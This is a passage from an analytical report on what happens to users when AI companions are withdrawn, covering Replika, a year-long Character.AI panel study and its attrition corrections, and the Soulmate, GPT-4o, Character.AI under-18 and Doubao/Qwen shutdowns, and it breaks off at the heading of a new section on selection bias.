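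Italy might offer a better comparison for long-term users. If Luka cut off Italian users after the order, they lost the whole companion, however long they had had it. Users elsewhere in Europe lost only erotic roleplay, and most could get it back by April. A survey of Italian and French users who had joined in 2020 could have compared a complete loss with a partial, temporary one. It would have needed enough Italian users to be informative, and some of them may have got around the block.

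### Losing a companion and having had one

Even a study of the February 2023 removal with reliable measures of loneliness and a sound comparison group would have estimated the effect of losing a companion, not the effect of having had one for years. If users became lonelier when they lost their companion, that would not show that the companion had been keeping loneliness away.

This would follow if people who lose a companion ended up in the same state as people who had never had one. Consider one person's loneliness at the same moment in three possible lives. Write K for their score if they keep the companion, R for their score if the company removes it, and N for their score if they had never started. The effect of the loss is R − K, and the effect of the years of companionship is K − N. Adding them gives

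(R − K) + (K − N) = R − N.

So the two effects cancel only if R = N. In the following example, the loss has the same effect in both columns, but the companion helped one person and harmed the other.

| Loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4 | Companion helped | Companion harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the companion (K) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Loses the companion (R) | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Never had one (N) | 2.6 | 2.2 |
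| Effect of the loss (R − K) | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Effect of the years of companionship (K − N) | −0.2 | +0.2 |

The person in the second column might have let friendships lapse over the years because the companion was easier company. Losing it then leaves them without the companion or those friends. Their grief would be just as real as that of the person in the first column, and a study of the removal would record the same increase. That grief doesn't show that the companion had been good for them, just as feeling terrible after quitting smoking doesn't show that cigarettes had been good for a smoker.

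R could also be better than N. A user quoted by The Decoder wrote that intimacy with a Replika had taught them to be vulnerable again, and that Luka had then destroyed this. If the user kept some of that openness after the removal, they were better off in one respect than if they had never started.

A little evidence suggests that losing a companion doesn't simply reverse the effects of gaining one. Yuan and colleagues compared people's writing before and after their first post about Replika and found that suicidal language rose relative to similar people. De Freitas and colleagues found that distressed language rose after Replika removed erotic roleplay. If the second change reversed the first, the two measures should have moved in opposite directions. Both studies are weak on this kind of outcome, so the comparison shouldn't carry much weight.

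Time might bring R closer to N. Grief usually fades, and Do and colleagues found that after the initial jump, the odds of a post expressing stress declined by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend. If someone's life two years after losing a companion resembled the life they would have had without one, researchers could learn something about the years of companionship from a long follow-up. The 2023 removal doesn't allow this for most long-term users, because they could get ERP back after seven weeks. Those who left in anger may have moved to another companion app, and so still had a companion.

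The loss was also partial. Lily Rose kept talking to Butterworth after she began refusing him, so his experience was closer to living with a partner who has turned cold than to a bereavement. Sex may also not have been what most users valued most. *Me and My Bot* (2026) finds that sexual roleplay was the main topic of under 8% of the posts about relationships in Reddit's companion forums, while companionship and romance were each the main topic of about six times as many. People may be reluctant to discuss sex in public, so this doesn't show how many used the feature. Still, a forecast of how a friend would feel if Replika shut down needs a different test.

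Researchers can therefore use the removal to check forecasts of what happens when a company takes away an intimate part of a companion without warning. A simulator should have predicted grief alongside demands for refunds, a reaction that lasted for weeks, some relief among people who had found the advances unwelcome, and pleasure mixed with distrust when the old version came back. The existing data are good enough to reject a forecast of mild annoyance that passes in a few days, but not to decide between a forecast that 2% of users would become depressed and one that 10% would.

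The forum posts might have supported one test of whether attachment deepens over the years. If it does, people who had been with their Replika for three years should have reacted more strongly to the removal than those who had been with theirs for three months. In a supplementary experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that a change in the companion's identity had a greater effect on mourning among users with higher subscription levels, which is at least consistent with this. But people who stayed for three years were probably more attached than average from the start. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know how attached each person was in their first few months, which the forum posts rarely show.

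## A year with Character.AI users, 2024 to 2026

A survey can ask the same people at different times how attached they are to a companion, which is hard to do with forum posts. The closest thing to such a record found by late 2026 comes from Character.AI, a platform where people chat with fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors and characters they invent. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 of its users between September 2024 and September 2025, then surveyed 439 of them again between August 2025 and May 2026, an average of 362.5 days later. This kind of study is called a panel, and each round is a wave.

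At the first survey, 49.5% of participants had already used Character.AI for more than a year. By the second, almost everyone still using it must have passed one year. But the longest answer option was "over one year", so the survey data can't be used to distinguish fourteen months of use from three years.

### What the surveys asked

The researchers recruited American native English speakers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to have used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three different chatbots. The three-chatbot requirement excluded anyone devoted to a single character, as Travis Butterworth was to Lily Rose, so the panel may have missed some of the most attached users.

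Both surveys measured three kinds of engagement. Intensity combined seven answers, including how long the person chatted each day, how many chatbots they could talk to about private matters, and whether they were proud to tell people they used chatbots. Self-disclosure combined three answers about how easily they opened up to a chatbot. For companionship, participants said what they used the chatbots for and described the relationship in a few keywords, which GPT-5-mini sorted into types of use.

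Well-being is the average of six answers on a seven-point scale, covering life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support from others. The second survey also asked how much time the participant had spent with other people in person over the past week.

Estimates of how common companionship is depend heavily on the measure used. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a single survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, with the same entry rules and probably many of the same people. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described the relationship in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the 237 who donated their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one companionship conversation. A forecast that half of users would treat a chatbot as a companion could therefore be about right or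 badly wrong, depending on which measure the forecaster meant.

### What carried over from one year to the next

The first set of models predicts each kind of engagement at the second survey from all three kinds at the first, adjusting for age, gender, relationship status and how long the person had used Character.AI. Intensity persisted with a coefficient of 0.43, meaning that someone one standard deviation above average at the first survey would typically be 0.43 standard deviations above average a year later.

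People who used chatbots more intensively at the start also used them more for companionship a year later (0.32) and confided in them more (0.28). Each additional standard deviation of intensity nearly doubled the odds of still using chatbots, which would raise a 75% chance of continuing to about 85%. Neither companionship use nor self-disclosure predicted who would continue.

A quarter of the returning participants, 108 people, had stopped using chatbots, and the researchers set their engagement to zero, which affects some results. Self-disclosure hardly seemed to persist in the full group (0.14), but it persisted much more among the 331 who had kept using chatbots (0.37). A simulator could forecast accurately how much continuing users confide and still do badly on the whole panel if it failed to predict who would leave.

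Among those 331, the number who described the relationship in companionship terms rose from 173 to 217. More specific descriptions changed less, from 40.2% to 42.3% for "supportive companion" and from 3.3% to 3.6% for romantic or intimate partner. A simulation in which half the users fell in love within the year would be inaccurate for this platform.

### The size of the link with well-being

To connect engagement with well-being, Zhang and colleagues estimated two equations together. Write X for one kind of engagement, W for well-being, and 1 and 2 for the waves. Leaving out the adjustments, the equations are

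X₂ = aX₁ + error

W₂ = rW₁ + bX₂ + cX₁ + error.

The first shows how far engagement persists (a). The second shows how later well-being relates to later engagement (b) and to earlier engagement (c) among people who started with the same well-being. The product of a and b is the indirect association, the part of the link between earlier engagement and later well-being that runs through continued engagement.

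| Kind of engagement | Persistence (a) | Link with later well-being (b) | Indirect association (a × b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0.42 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Companionship, from people's descriptions | 0.28 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Companionship, from their stated purpose | 0.23 | −0.06 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Self-disclosure | 0.29 | −0.07 | −0.02 |

All of these figures are in standard deviations. The spread of the six answers implies that one standard deviation of well-being is about 1.4 points, so −0.03 is about 0.04 points on the seven-point scale. Changing one of the six answers by one point would move the score four times as far. *The Rise of AI Companions* uses 0.10 as the smallest effect of interest. That threshold is a little unfair to an indirect association, because the product of two fractions is smaller than either, but even the −0.08 falls short of it.

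Detecting a coefficient of −0.03 directly, with 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, would take roughly

7.85 × 0.42 / 0.03² ≈ 3,700 people,

where 0.42 is the share of variation in well-being that the model leaves unexplained. The panel could reach statistical significance with 439 because it estimated the two links separately, and each is larger than their product.

Simulating 3,700 users is easy but, as with Ming's simulated lives, a larger sample doesn't remove bias. An error of 0.04 points for each standard deviation of intensity could hide or double the association. There is no evidence from simulations of ordinary life that simulators are this precise.

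Well-being was very stable, with r at about 0.75. A forecast that each person would be about as happy next year as this year would already do well, and would lose very little accuracy by ignoring chatbot use. A simulator could therefore predict individual well-being fairly well while being completely wrong about the effects of companionship. It should at least beat this simple forecast before getting any credit.

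Small differences could still add up over the years. The −0.03 is diluted because many heavy users had cut back or stopped by the second survey, so for someone who stays a heavy user the −0.08 is more relevant. Suppose that it is causal, that it applies afresh each year, and that three-quarters of any existing gap carries over to the next year. After five years the gap would be

0.08 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴) ≈ 0.24

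standard deviations, or about a third of a point. That might be worth worrying about, but a one-year panel can't check any of the three assumptions over five years.

### Time with other people

The researchers' explanation is that time with chatbots displaces time with other people, which makes users less happy. When they added in-person time to the model, greater intensity of chatbot use was associated with less in-person time (−0.17), which was in turn associated with lower well-being (the coefficient between in-person time and well-being was 0.14). This gives an indirect association of about −0.02 between intensity and well-being.

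The abstract's claim that lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" the links with well-being seems too strong. With in-person time in the model, the remaining link between intensity and well-being was −0.06, so in-person time accounts for about 30% of the total link. The share is similar for companionship and self-disclosure. The −0.06 was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the link is zero. Among the 331 continuing users, the remaining link was −0.11 and significant.

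### The 743 people who did not return

Only 37.1% of this panel returned. This loss of participants between waves, called attrition, also occurs in shorter studies. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed 110 companion users for four weeks and kept 76% of them. In the year-long study of social chatbots in four countries, 979 of 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, according to PsyPost.

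By the second survey of the Character.AI panel, 59.54% of the original participants, about 704 people, were no longer active on Prolific, so the researchers couldn't contact them. They made up roughly 95% of everyone lost from the panel. Of the 478 or so who were still active, 92% took the second survey.

This doesn't mean the loss was random. People might stop doing paid surveys because they have found a job or a partner, or because they are too ill. Happier people and heavier users were both less likely to return. Someone with a 37% chance of returning would have about a 30% chance if they were one standard deviation happier, and about a 27% chance if their use were one standard deviation heavier. Single people were more likely to return, and their share rose from 40.6% of the first wave to 51.9% of the second.

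The donated chat histories have a similar gap. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, happier users and those who used the app more were less likely to donate their conversations, other things being equal. If a researcher built a simulator from those conversations and tested it on the returning panel members, these users would be scarce in both groups, so the simulator could pass and still be wrong about Character.AI's users in general.

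### How the Heckman correction works

Zhang and colleagues tried to account for attrition with the Heckman correction, a method for estimating relationships in a whole group when outcomes are known for only part of it. They applied it in three steps in their analysis of well-being.

They first estimated the probability that each of the 1,182 participants would return. Their probit model adds up a score s from baseline answers, such as age, well-being and intensity, and the number of Prolific tasks the person had previously completed to researchers' satisfaction. It then converts s into a probability, Φ(s), the area under a normal curve to the left of s.

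Next, they calculated a quantity called the inverse Mills ratio,

λ = φ(s) / Φ(s),

where φ(s) is the height of the curve at s. For someone with an 80% chance of returning, λ is 0.35. For someone with a 20% chance, it is 1.40. A person who returns against the odds probably had some reason that the first survey didn't record, and λ estimates the average strength of such reasons among returning people with the same score.

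Finally, they added λ to each equation as if it were another characteristic. Suppose some people returned because they had lost their jobs and needed the $10. Losing a job would probably also make them unhappier, so people with a high λ would tend to be less happy than their other answers predict. The coefficient on λ would absorb this pattern, which might otherwise distort the link between chatbots and well-being. (For the models of how engagement persists, the researchers estimated the return and outcome equations jointly, which rests on the same idea.)

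The correction is only convincing if a variable affects whether people return but does not directly affect the outcome. Without such a variable, λ contains much the same information as the rest of the equation, and the correction depends on the exact shape of the normal curve. The researchers used the number of approved Prolific tasks, which was the strongest predictor of returning, and left it out of the outcome equations.

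That is fairly plausible for well-being but less so for time with other people, since someone who has completed thousands of online tasks may spend much of the day alone at a screen. The coefficient on λ was close to zero in the well-being equations, which is mildly reassuring, but it was 0.15 to 0.18 and clearly significant in the equations for in-person time. This could be the attrition bias that the method is meant to detect, or the assumption could be wrong. The equations for in-person time also omit baseline well-being, which is used to calculate λ, so the coefficient may partly reflect happier people spending more time with others.

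The method also assumes that the unrecorded influences on returning and on the outcome follow a joint normal distribution. Nobody can check this for the 743 people whose outcomes are missing.

### Did life satisfaction fall?

Average life satisfaction was 4.99 among all 1,182 participants at the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned a year later. Happier people were less likely to return, so the average would have been lower at the second survey even if nobody had changed.

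In the model of who returned, the coefficient on well-being is −0.32. This roughly suggests that returners started about 0.32 standard deviations below the others, or about 0.20 below the whole sample. If life satisfaction followed the same pattern, the returners began at about 4.66, which would account for more than half of the fall. Heavier users were also happier at the start and less likely to return, which would explain some of the rest. The returners' own average at the first survey would show how much their life satisfaction fell.

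The main models don't have this problem, because they compare each returning person's score with their earlier one. But a forecast that scores would fall by 0.58 points in a fixed group of users shouldn't count as correct.

### Whether the chatbots made people less happy

Everyone in the panel already used Character.AI, so there are no non-users to compare them with. The four-country study included non-users, since only 26% to 30% of participants used chatbots socially at any one wave. PsyPost reports that its surveys also covered events such as breakups and moves, but participants still chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot.

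Another weakness is that the table links engagement and well-being as reported in the same survey, so a recent breakup could explain both heavier use and lower well-being. The direct association between engagement at the first survey and later well-being was only −0.03 or −0.04 and never significant.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether timing mattered by simulating engagement between the two surveys as a weighted mixture of the two measurements plus random noise. The association between engagement and well-being stayed negative for every mixture but weakened as more weight went to the first survey. We'd expect this if people turn to chatbots when they are unhappy, but it would also happen if the effects of chatbot use fade within months.

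The researchers measured in-person time only once, so they could not show that Character.AI use displaced it. Heavy users who saw few people in 2026 may have seen just as few in 2024. The researchers also had no information about changes to Character.AI's models or moderation during the study. The company restricted minors' use in that period, but everyone in the panel was an adult.

The association between chatbot use and well-being can be positive or negative, depending on the comparison. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, heavier users reported higher well-being (0.27), although this link disappeared among people who mainly wanted companionship. The intensity score includes pride in using chatbots, which contented people may be more willing to express. The two results are compatible because the earlier study compares different people at one time, while the later one accounts for how happy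 each person was a year before. Neither estimates how chatbots affect people. The title of Stanford HAI's article about the earlier study, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), suggests a change that a single survey can't show.

The best evidence for displacement comes from an experiment on ChatGPT users rather than Character.AI users. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Compared with the one-day group, the fourteen-day group became less lonely (−0.10), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some said they had asked other people for help they would normally have sought from AI.

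This makes it more plausible that AI use can crowd out human contact. But 84.4% of participants mainly used AI for productivity, and giving up a productivity tool is different from giving up a companion. Participants also knew they were abstaining, which could have encouraged them to make an effort socially. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they could use AI again (−0.16), so the freed-up time can't fully explain it.

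### Forecasts the panel can score

A researcher could give a simulator the first-wave answers of the 439 people who returned, have it predict their second-wave answers, and compare the predictions with what they reported. This would test forecasts of who had stopped using chatbots, how intensively the others used them, whether they had come to see the chatbot as a companion, and how happy each person was. It would also test whether the simulator reproduced the weak negative association between engagement and well-being. However, the interval for the indirect association of intensity runs from −0.07 to just below zero, so the data can rule out forecasts of large average differences more easily than they can distinguish among forecasts of small ones.

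These tests need individual participants' answers, but Zhang and colleagues allow only their own team to access the data. Other researchers can compare a simulator only with the published averages and coefficients, unless the team runs the tests for them.

The panel can't be used to score a forecast of what would have happened to these people without Character.AI. Its two surveys also can't show whether someone's mood collapsed in March and recovered by June. The people who quit are especially hard to forecast from these results. Leaving them out strengthened the link between intensity of use and lower well-being from −0.08 to −0.12, which suggests they were less happy than a straight line from heavy use down to none would predict. They may have quit because their lives were going badly, or they may have felt worse without the chatbots.

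The surveys also did not ask whether people were glad they had started. The closest question was whether they would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available, and the average answer at the first survey was 4.97 out of 7. Like the Replika users' expected mourning, this is a prediction about a loss that had not yet happened.

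## Other companions withdrawn between 2023 and 2026

The adults in the Character.AI panel only predicted how sorry they would be to lose their chatbots. In four other cases between 2023 and 2026, users did lose theirs. The companion app Soulmate closed. OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o, brought it back and then retired it. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s, and two of China's largest chatbots stopped running the characters their users had made. Some of these people lost more than Replika's users did in 2023, but researchers measured even less of what happened to them.

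### Soulmate

Soulmate shut down in September 2023, and Syracuse University puts the number of people affected in the thousands. Al-Sibai reports in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI “Soulmate” App Suddenly Shuts Down* that users learned late that month that they had a week left. According to Scientific American, they realised the app was in trouble a few days before they lost access.

Jaime Banks, who studies human–robot relationships at Syracuse, saw users discussing the closure online and obtained ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours, so she could question people before the loss. This was impossible with Replika, whose users had no warning. *Deletion, departure, death* (2024) draws on written answers from 58 users in the days before and after the closure. Most described a complex experience that resembled a death, literally or metaphorically. Many had planned for the end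 with their companion, and most saved its persona so they could recreate it on another platform.

Dawson (2023), in *What happens when your AI girlfriend dies?*, interviewed Felix, an IT specialist from Finland who told his AI girlfriend of five months that new rulers were shutting down her world and that he had to rescue her.

A forecast that the closure would end these relationships would have been wrong about most of the 58 participants. But people who didn't mind the closure and simply deleted the app were unlikely to volunteer for the study. The questions were open-ended, so there are no loneliness scores. Participants answered within the first few days, so we can't tell whether any of them were still talking to the recreated companion a year later.

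### GPT-4o

GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, but some people treated it as a friend or partner. Wu (2026) gives the dates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT and removed it. OpenAI restored it after protests, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that this was for paying users. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

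Between the two removals, from late September 2025, ChatGPT could switch users to another model when a conversation turned to a sensitive or emotional topic, even if they had chosen GPT-4o. Someone who confided in GPT-4o might therefore have lost it for those conversations months before the February retirement. After the retirement, OpenAI still offered developers a fixed version from November 2024. A user with some technical skill could have rebuilt the companion on that version, although ChatGPT had been running a later one.

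Most of the evidence about users comes from their posts. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes grieving users, including one who wished for "a chance to say goodbye" to an AI friend called Hugh. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) found grief in Japanese and English posts just after the August switch, along with complaints that GPT-5 reasoned badly.

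Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 original posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the retired model, sorted the posts by theme, by the reason given for keeping GPT-4o, and by what the writer demanded. Users valued the relationships and habits they had formed over time, and many doubted that the newer models were adequate replacements. But the hashtag selects for people who objected to the retirement, so the posts can't show what share of the people who confided in GPT-4o were distressed to lose it.

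*Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested claims behind the protest, such as the claim that the newer models were colder, but it assessed the models, not their users. The later study by De Freitas and colleagues counted emotional posts around the August change. None of this work measured anyone's loneliness or depression before and after.

That is a pity, because many of the same people lost GPT-4o twice, apparently without notice in August and with two weeks' notice in February. Surveying them both times could have helped researchers study whether notice makes a loss easier. The answer would still have been uncertain, because users had reversed the first removal, while the second was meant to be final. Users also had 190 days in between to find something else, and those who still depended on GPT-4o in February were probably the most attached.

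### Character.AI's under-18s

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, with a daily time limit until then. Teenagers could still use characters to make things like stories and videos after the change. Adults kept full access, so this is the only one of the four withdrawals in which only some of a service's users lost their companions.

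The age limit is hard to use for a regression discontinuity design because the users just under 18, who are the easiest to compare with those who had just turned 18, lost access only briefly. A user who was a week short of 18 on 25 November lost her companion for a week. A 14-year-old faced four years without it, but there are no 14-year-olds who kept access to serve as a comparison group. Some teenagers will also have given a false age.

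It is unclear whether anyone followed the teenagers who lost access. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, summarises an MIT Media Lab analysis of posts from five online communities, including one for Character.AI. The analysis found that distress depended less on the technical change than on how people interpreted it. Some believed that their companion still existed but that the company had trapped or censored it. Forum posts rarely give the writer's age, so they are poor evidence of how teenagers reacted.

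### What China's rules require

The largest withdrawal took place in China around 15 July 2026, when the country's first rules on AI companions took effect. Five government agencies had issued these rules, the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, on 10 April. They cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to the Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

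Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, summarise the main provisions:

- Providers must not induce emotional dependence that damages a user's real relationships.
- They must not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and they need a way to identify minors and a special mode for them.
- They must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and remind them after every two hours of continuous use.
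- They must let users copy and delete their data, including chat histories.
- They must give advance notice before ending a service, or announce the closure promptly if that is impossible. The rules set no minimum period.

The ban on virtual partners applies only to minors, but ByteDance and Alibaba also removed characters for adults from their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, which the text didn't explicitly require. Lv (2026), in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*, reports that companies were unsure how to comply because regulators hadn't published detailed standards. The Star's *Beijing edict leaves Chinese with virtual lovers heartbroken*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the technology executive Zhou Hongyi, who thought platforms were saving resources by dropping a product with high risks and low returns. Both explanations could be true.

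Users, reporters and researchers also disagree about the right to keep chat histories. The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone* says the measures give users no right to take their data with them, which seems too strong given the rule on copying. But a copied chat history can't work as a companion by itself, and the rules don't require a format that another app could load.

### Eleven days' notice

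Doubao and Qwen are general assistants that also let users build "agents", characters with their own personality, background and voice. Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026) reports that both apps told users on 4 July that they would remove these characters on 15 July. *Doubao, Qwen, and Yuanbao Took Down Their Agents* (2026) dates Doubao's notice a day earlier, as do Yuan, Wang and colleagues in part of their paper. Lv's article gives 3 June for both apps, probably a slip for July. Doubao's users therefore had 11 or 12 days' notice.

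Qwen's users may have had only six. According to The Next Web, Alibaba disabled human-like and user-made characters on 10 July and its other agents on 15 July. Yuan, Wang and colleagues found notices with both dates but couldn't establish whether Alibaba had planned two stages or changed its schedule.

The two companies also treated old conversations differently. ByteDance let Doubao's users read theirs, but not add to them, until 15 October, after which they could no longer view or recover anything in the app. Alibaba told Qwen's users that they would lose their characters' settings and past conversations at the shutdown. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Doubao and Alibaba’s Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026) gives the 15 October deadline for both apps, but The Next Web and the notices that Yuan, Wang and colleagues describe contradict this for Qwen. TechNode may have merged the two announcements.

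Nobody has published the number of people who lost a companion. The Next Web reports that Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May 2026 and Qwen had 167 million, but most of them may never have made a character. ByteDance said in 2024 that users had built more than 8 million agents on Doubao, which then had 26 million monthly users. The agent count is two years old and includes study helpers and copywriters as well as companions, and some users made several agents.

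### What users told reporters

Some of the people who spoke to reporters had been with the same companion for about two years. Fu interviewed Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend in that time. She cried for days and said she never got to say goodbye. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* describes a postgraduate in Kunming, also 24 and surnamed Li, whose companion was Scaramouche, a character from the video game *Genshin Impact*. She credited him with pulling her out of self-doubt and at one point talked to him for more than five hours a day. After the shutdown she tried to recreate him on other platforms, but each version disappointed her.

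Evangeline Qi, another 24-year-old, had been talking to her AI boyfriend for nearly two years. When Bloomberg interviewed her, she and a friend were extracting his memories to rebuild him elsewhere. She compared it to a long-distance relationship, in which you don't leave someone for forgetting a few things.

Like the complaints about Xiaoice's filter, these accounts don't show how common the distress was, because reporters writing about heartbroken users seek them out. Some of the interviews also took place before the shutdown. Yan Yongqi, a 19-year-old who had exchanged 280,000 messages with her AI boyfriend since May 2025, told Bloomberg that the prospect of losing him made her feel she couldn't go on living. The article doesn't cover how she was in August.

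A woman surnamed Chen grieved for a companion that may have been bad for her. In November 2025 she built a Doubao character from her ex-boyfriend's background, personality and recorded voice, and by July she had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. Sixth Tone reports that she became addicted to the chats and that they made her cling harder to the past. Yet she felt a wave of grief when the character disappeared, paid for a replacement on another platform, and would gladly have paid Doubao to bring it back.

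Other reactions were milder. A user in Tianjin surnamed Tang had used her characters to develop stories. She tried ByteDance's companion app, Maoxiang, but disliked the ads and the way characters slipped out of their roles, and more or less gave up. Lumi Yu, a 21-year-old student, told Bloomberg that she wouldn't invest her emotions in AI again and planned to take up hobbies. If she followed through, the shutdown might eventually have left her better off than keeping her companion would have, but nobody has reported whether she did.

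### The one study published since August

*When AI Companions Disappear*, published in September 2026, is the only study of these users found by early October. Yuan, Wang and colleagues searched RedNote, a Chinese social network, for posts about the shutdowns between 10 April and 10 August. They used a language model to screen 4,035 posts, and it classified 1,556 as relevant. The researchers sampled 120 of these and analysed the 89 that were still online, along with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies. They sorted the text into themes and did not measure users' loneliness, mood or regret.

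The study is most informative about attempts to save a companion. People moved their characters' descriptions and chat histories to other apps, or rebuilt them with models they could run or rent themselves. The result often kept the facts but didn't seem to be the same companion. One user felt they had lost their lover a second time, because the companion's manner had changed after the move. Another, who had spent nearly three years with a companion, thought that a copy with the same character and memories wouldn't be the same companion. But some attempts worked. One user could still talk naturally with a companion that remembered details of their earlier conversations, and another felt that a rebuilt companion had really returned.

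A simulator would therefore be wrong if it predicted that everyone, or no one, would accept a transferred companion. It could also easily miss practical obstacles. When one commenter recommended rebuilding a companion on a home computer, another replied that they didn't have a computer.

The shutdown also set users against one another. Some Doubao users urged others to leave bad reviews of Maoxiang to put pressure on ByteDance, and called people who moved there traitors. Maoxiang users objected that the bad reviews would endanger relationships unrelated to Doubao. Other users shared export tools, or sorted and saved strangers' chat histories for them. A simulator that models each user alone with an app can't reproduce the fights or the help, although both probably affected how people felt.

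The missing posts are a serious limitation. By the time the researchers came back for the full discussions, 18% of the sampled posts from before the shutdown had disappeared, compared with 41% of those from after it. People may have deleted their posts because they felt better and were embarrassed, or because they felt worse and left the site. RedNote may also have removed some. The study therefore has the least complete data on the period that matters most for forecasting how people recover. Yuan, Wang and colleagues also couldn't generally verify how long anyone had used a companion, or whether each commenter had one.

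The Next Web describes a survey of 612 users of companion apps in mainland China. Users who were more attached were less lonely and reported higher well-being, but they answered the survey only once.

### Comparing Doubao with Qwen

Comparing the two apps could show whether keeping old conversations helps users. Users of both lost their companions, but only Doubao's users could still read their old conversations. It isn't obvious which group should have done better. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who researches AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should let users save memories and mourn. But the MIT analysis found that people who think a loss is reversible may get stuck trying to restore the old personality from archived chats.

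Suppose a researcher had measured the loneliness of long-term users on a four-point scale three times, with these invented results:

| | Before the notices | September | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Qwen | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

By September, loneliness has risen by 0.2 on Doubao and by 0.4 on Qwen. The difference-in-differences is −0.2, so the archive seems to have limited the rise. By December, two months after the archive closes, the total rise is 0.4 on Doubao and 0.3 on Qwen, and the estimate is +0.1. In this example, the archive only postponed the worst of the grief. Researchers who stopped measuring in September would have concluded that archives help.

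The most obvious problem with this comparison is that the two apps had different users. The calculation allows for Doubao's users being lonelier to begin with, but not for the possibility that they reacted more strongly to the same loss. If most long-term characters on Doubao were romantic partners and most on Qwen were study helpers, Doubao's users would suffer more with or without an archive. A researcher would need to compare people with similar companions and histories. Qwen may not have had enough of these users, since nearly all the users the press interviewed seem to have used Doubao.

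Besides the archive, Doubao's users probably had several more days of notice, and ByteDance directed them to Maoxiang, where they could build a new character. If they fared better, any of these three advantages could be the reason.

Some Qwen users had an archive anyway. Alibaba's notice advised people to copy or export their conversations before the shutdown, and one RedNote user said Qwen allowed export and backup. Another complained that Doubao had no way to export conversations, although ByteDance's notice had suggested exporting text. So a Qwen user who saved their conversations could have ended up with a better record than a Doubao user who didn't. The researcher should compare all Qwen users with all Doubao users, regardless of what they saved, because people who saved everything were probably more attached. This would estimate the effect of being offered an archive, which is likely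 to be smaller than the effect of having one.

Even a first survey from early July would understate how much users changed if they were already anxious before the notices came out. Tang was worried in May, when she heard about the new rules, though she assumed Doubao's characters would be spared. Such early anxiety would distort the comparison between the apps only if users of one had been more worried than users of the other. The two apps' users also read the same posts on RedNote, and some people probably had characters on both.

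Comparing Doubao users with Qwen users couldn't show how losing a companion affects people, because both groups lost theirs. Adults on Xingye, MiniMax's dedicated companion app, would be a better comparison group because the app kept running. Its new restrictions applied mostly to minors, who needed a guardian's details and couldn't use it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. But people who choose a dedicated companion app may be more committed than people who made a character inside a general assistant. Companies may also have kept companions running where users were most attached or paid the most.

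All these comparisons need scores from before July, and there is no public sign that anyone collected them. ByteDance and Alibaba presumably know how often and for how long each person talked to a character, but those records would measure use, not loneliness.

The table covers all four withdrawals.

| Withdrawal | Notice | Completeness of loss | Replacement available | Quality of outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
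| Soulmate, September 2023 | A week at most | Complete, since the whole app closed | Other apps, where most of those surveyed planned to recreate their companion | Low: written answers from 58 users within days of the closure |
| GPT-4o, 7 August 2025 and 13 February 2026 | Apparently none, then about two weeks | Partial: users lost the model but kept ChatGPT | Newer models in ChatGPT, and an older version of GPT-4o for developers | Low: many thousands of posts, mostly from people who objected |
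| Character.AI for under-18s, by 25 November 2025 | About four weeks | Partial: no open-ended chat, but other uses of characters remained | Stories and videos with characters, or other apps | Very low: forum posts that rarely give the writer's age |
| Doubao and Qwen, July 2026 | 11 or 12 days on Doubao, 6 to 11 on Qwen | Characters stopped on both; Doubao kept an archive until 15 October, Qwen kept none | Maoxiang, Xingye and other companion apps, without the old companion's memory unless users moved it themselves | Low: press interviews and one study of 89 online discussions |

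## Who starts, who stays and who is counted

The people who mourned their Soulmate or Doubao companions chose to start using the app, were still using it when it ended, and then answered a survey, spoke to a reporter or posted online. Most people who try a companion app probably don't do all of this. Selection bias is error caused by systematic differences between the people observed and the people a conclusion is about. Collecting more posts or interviews of the same kind does not reduce it.

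Starting, staying and being counted can each push a result in a different direction, so it helps to take them separately.

### Who starts

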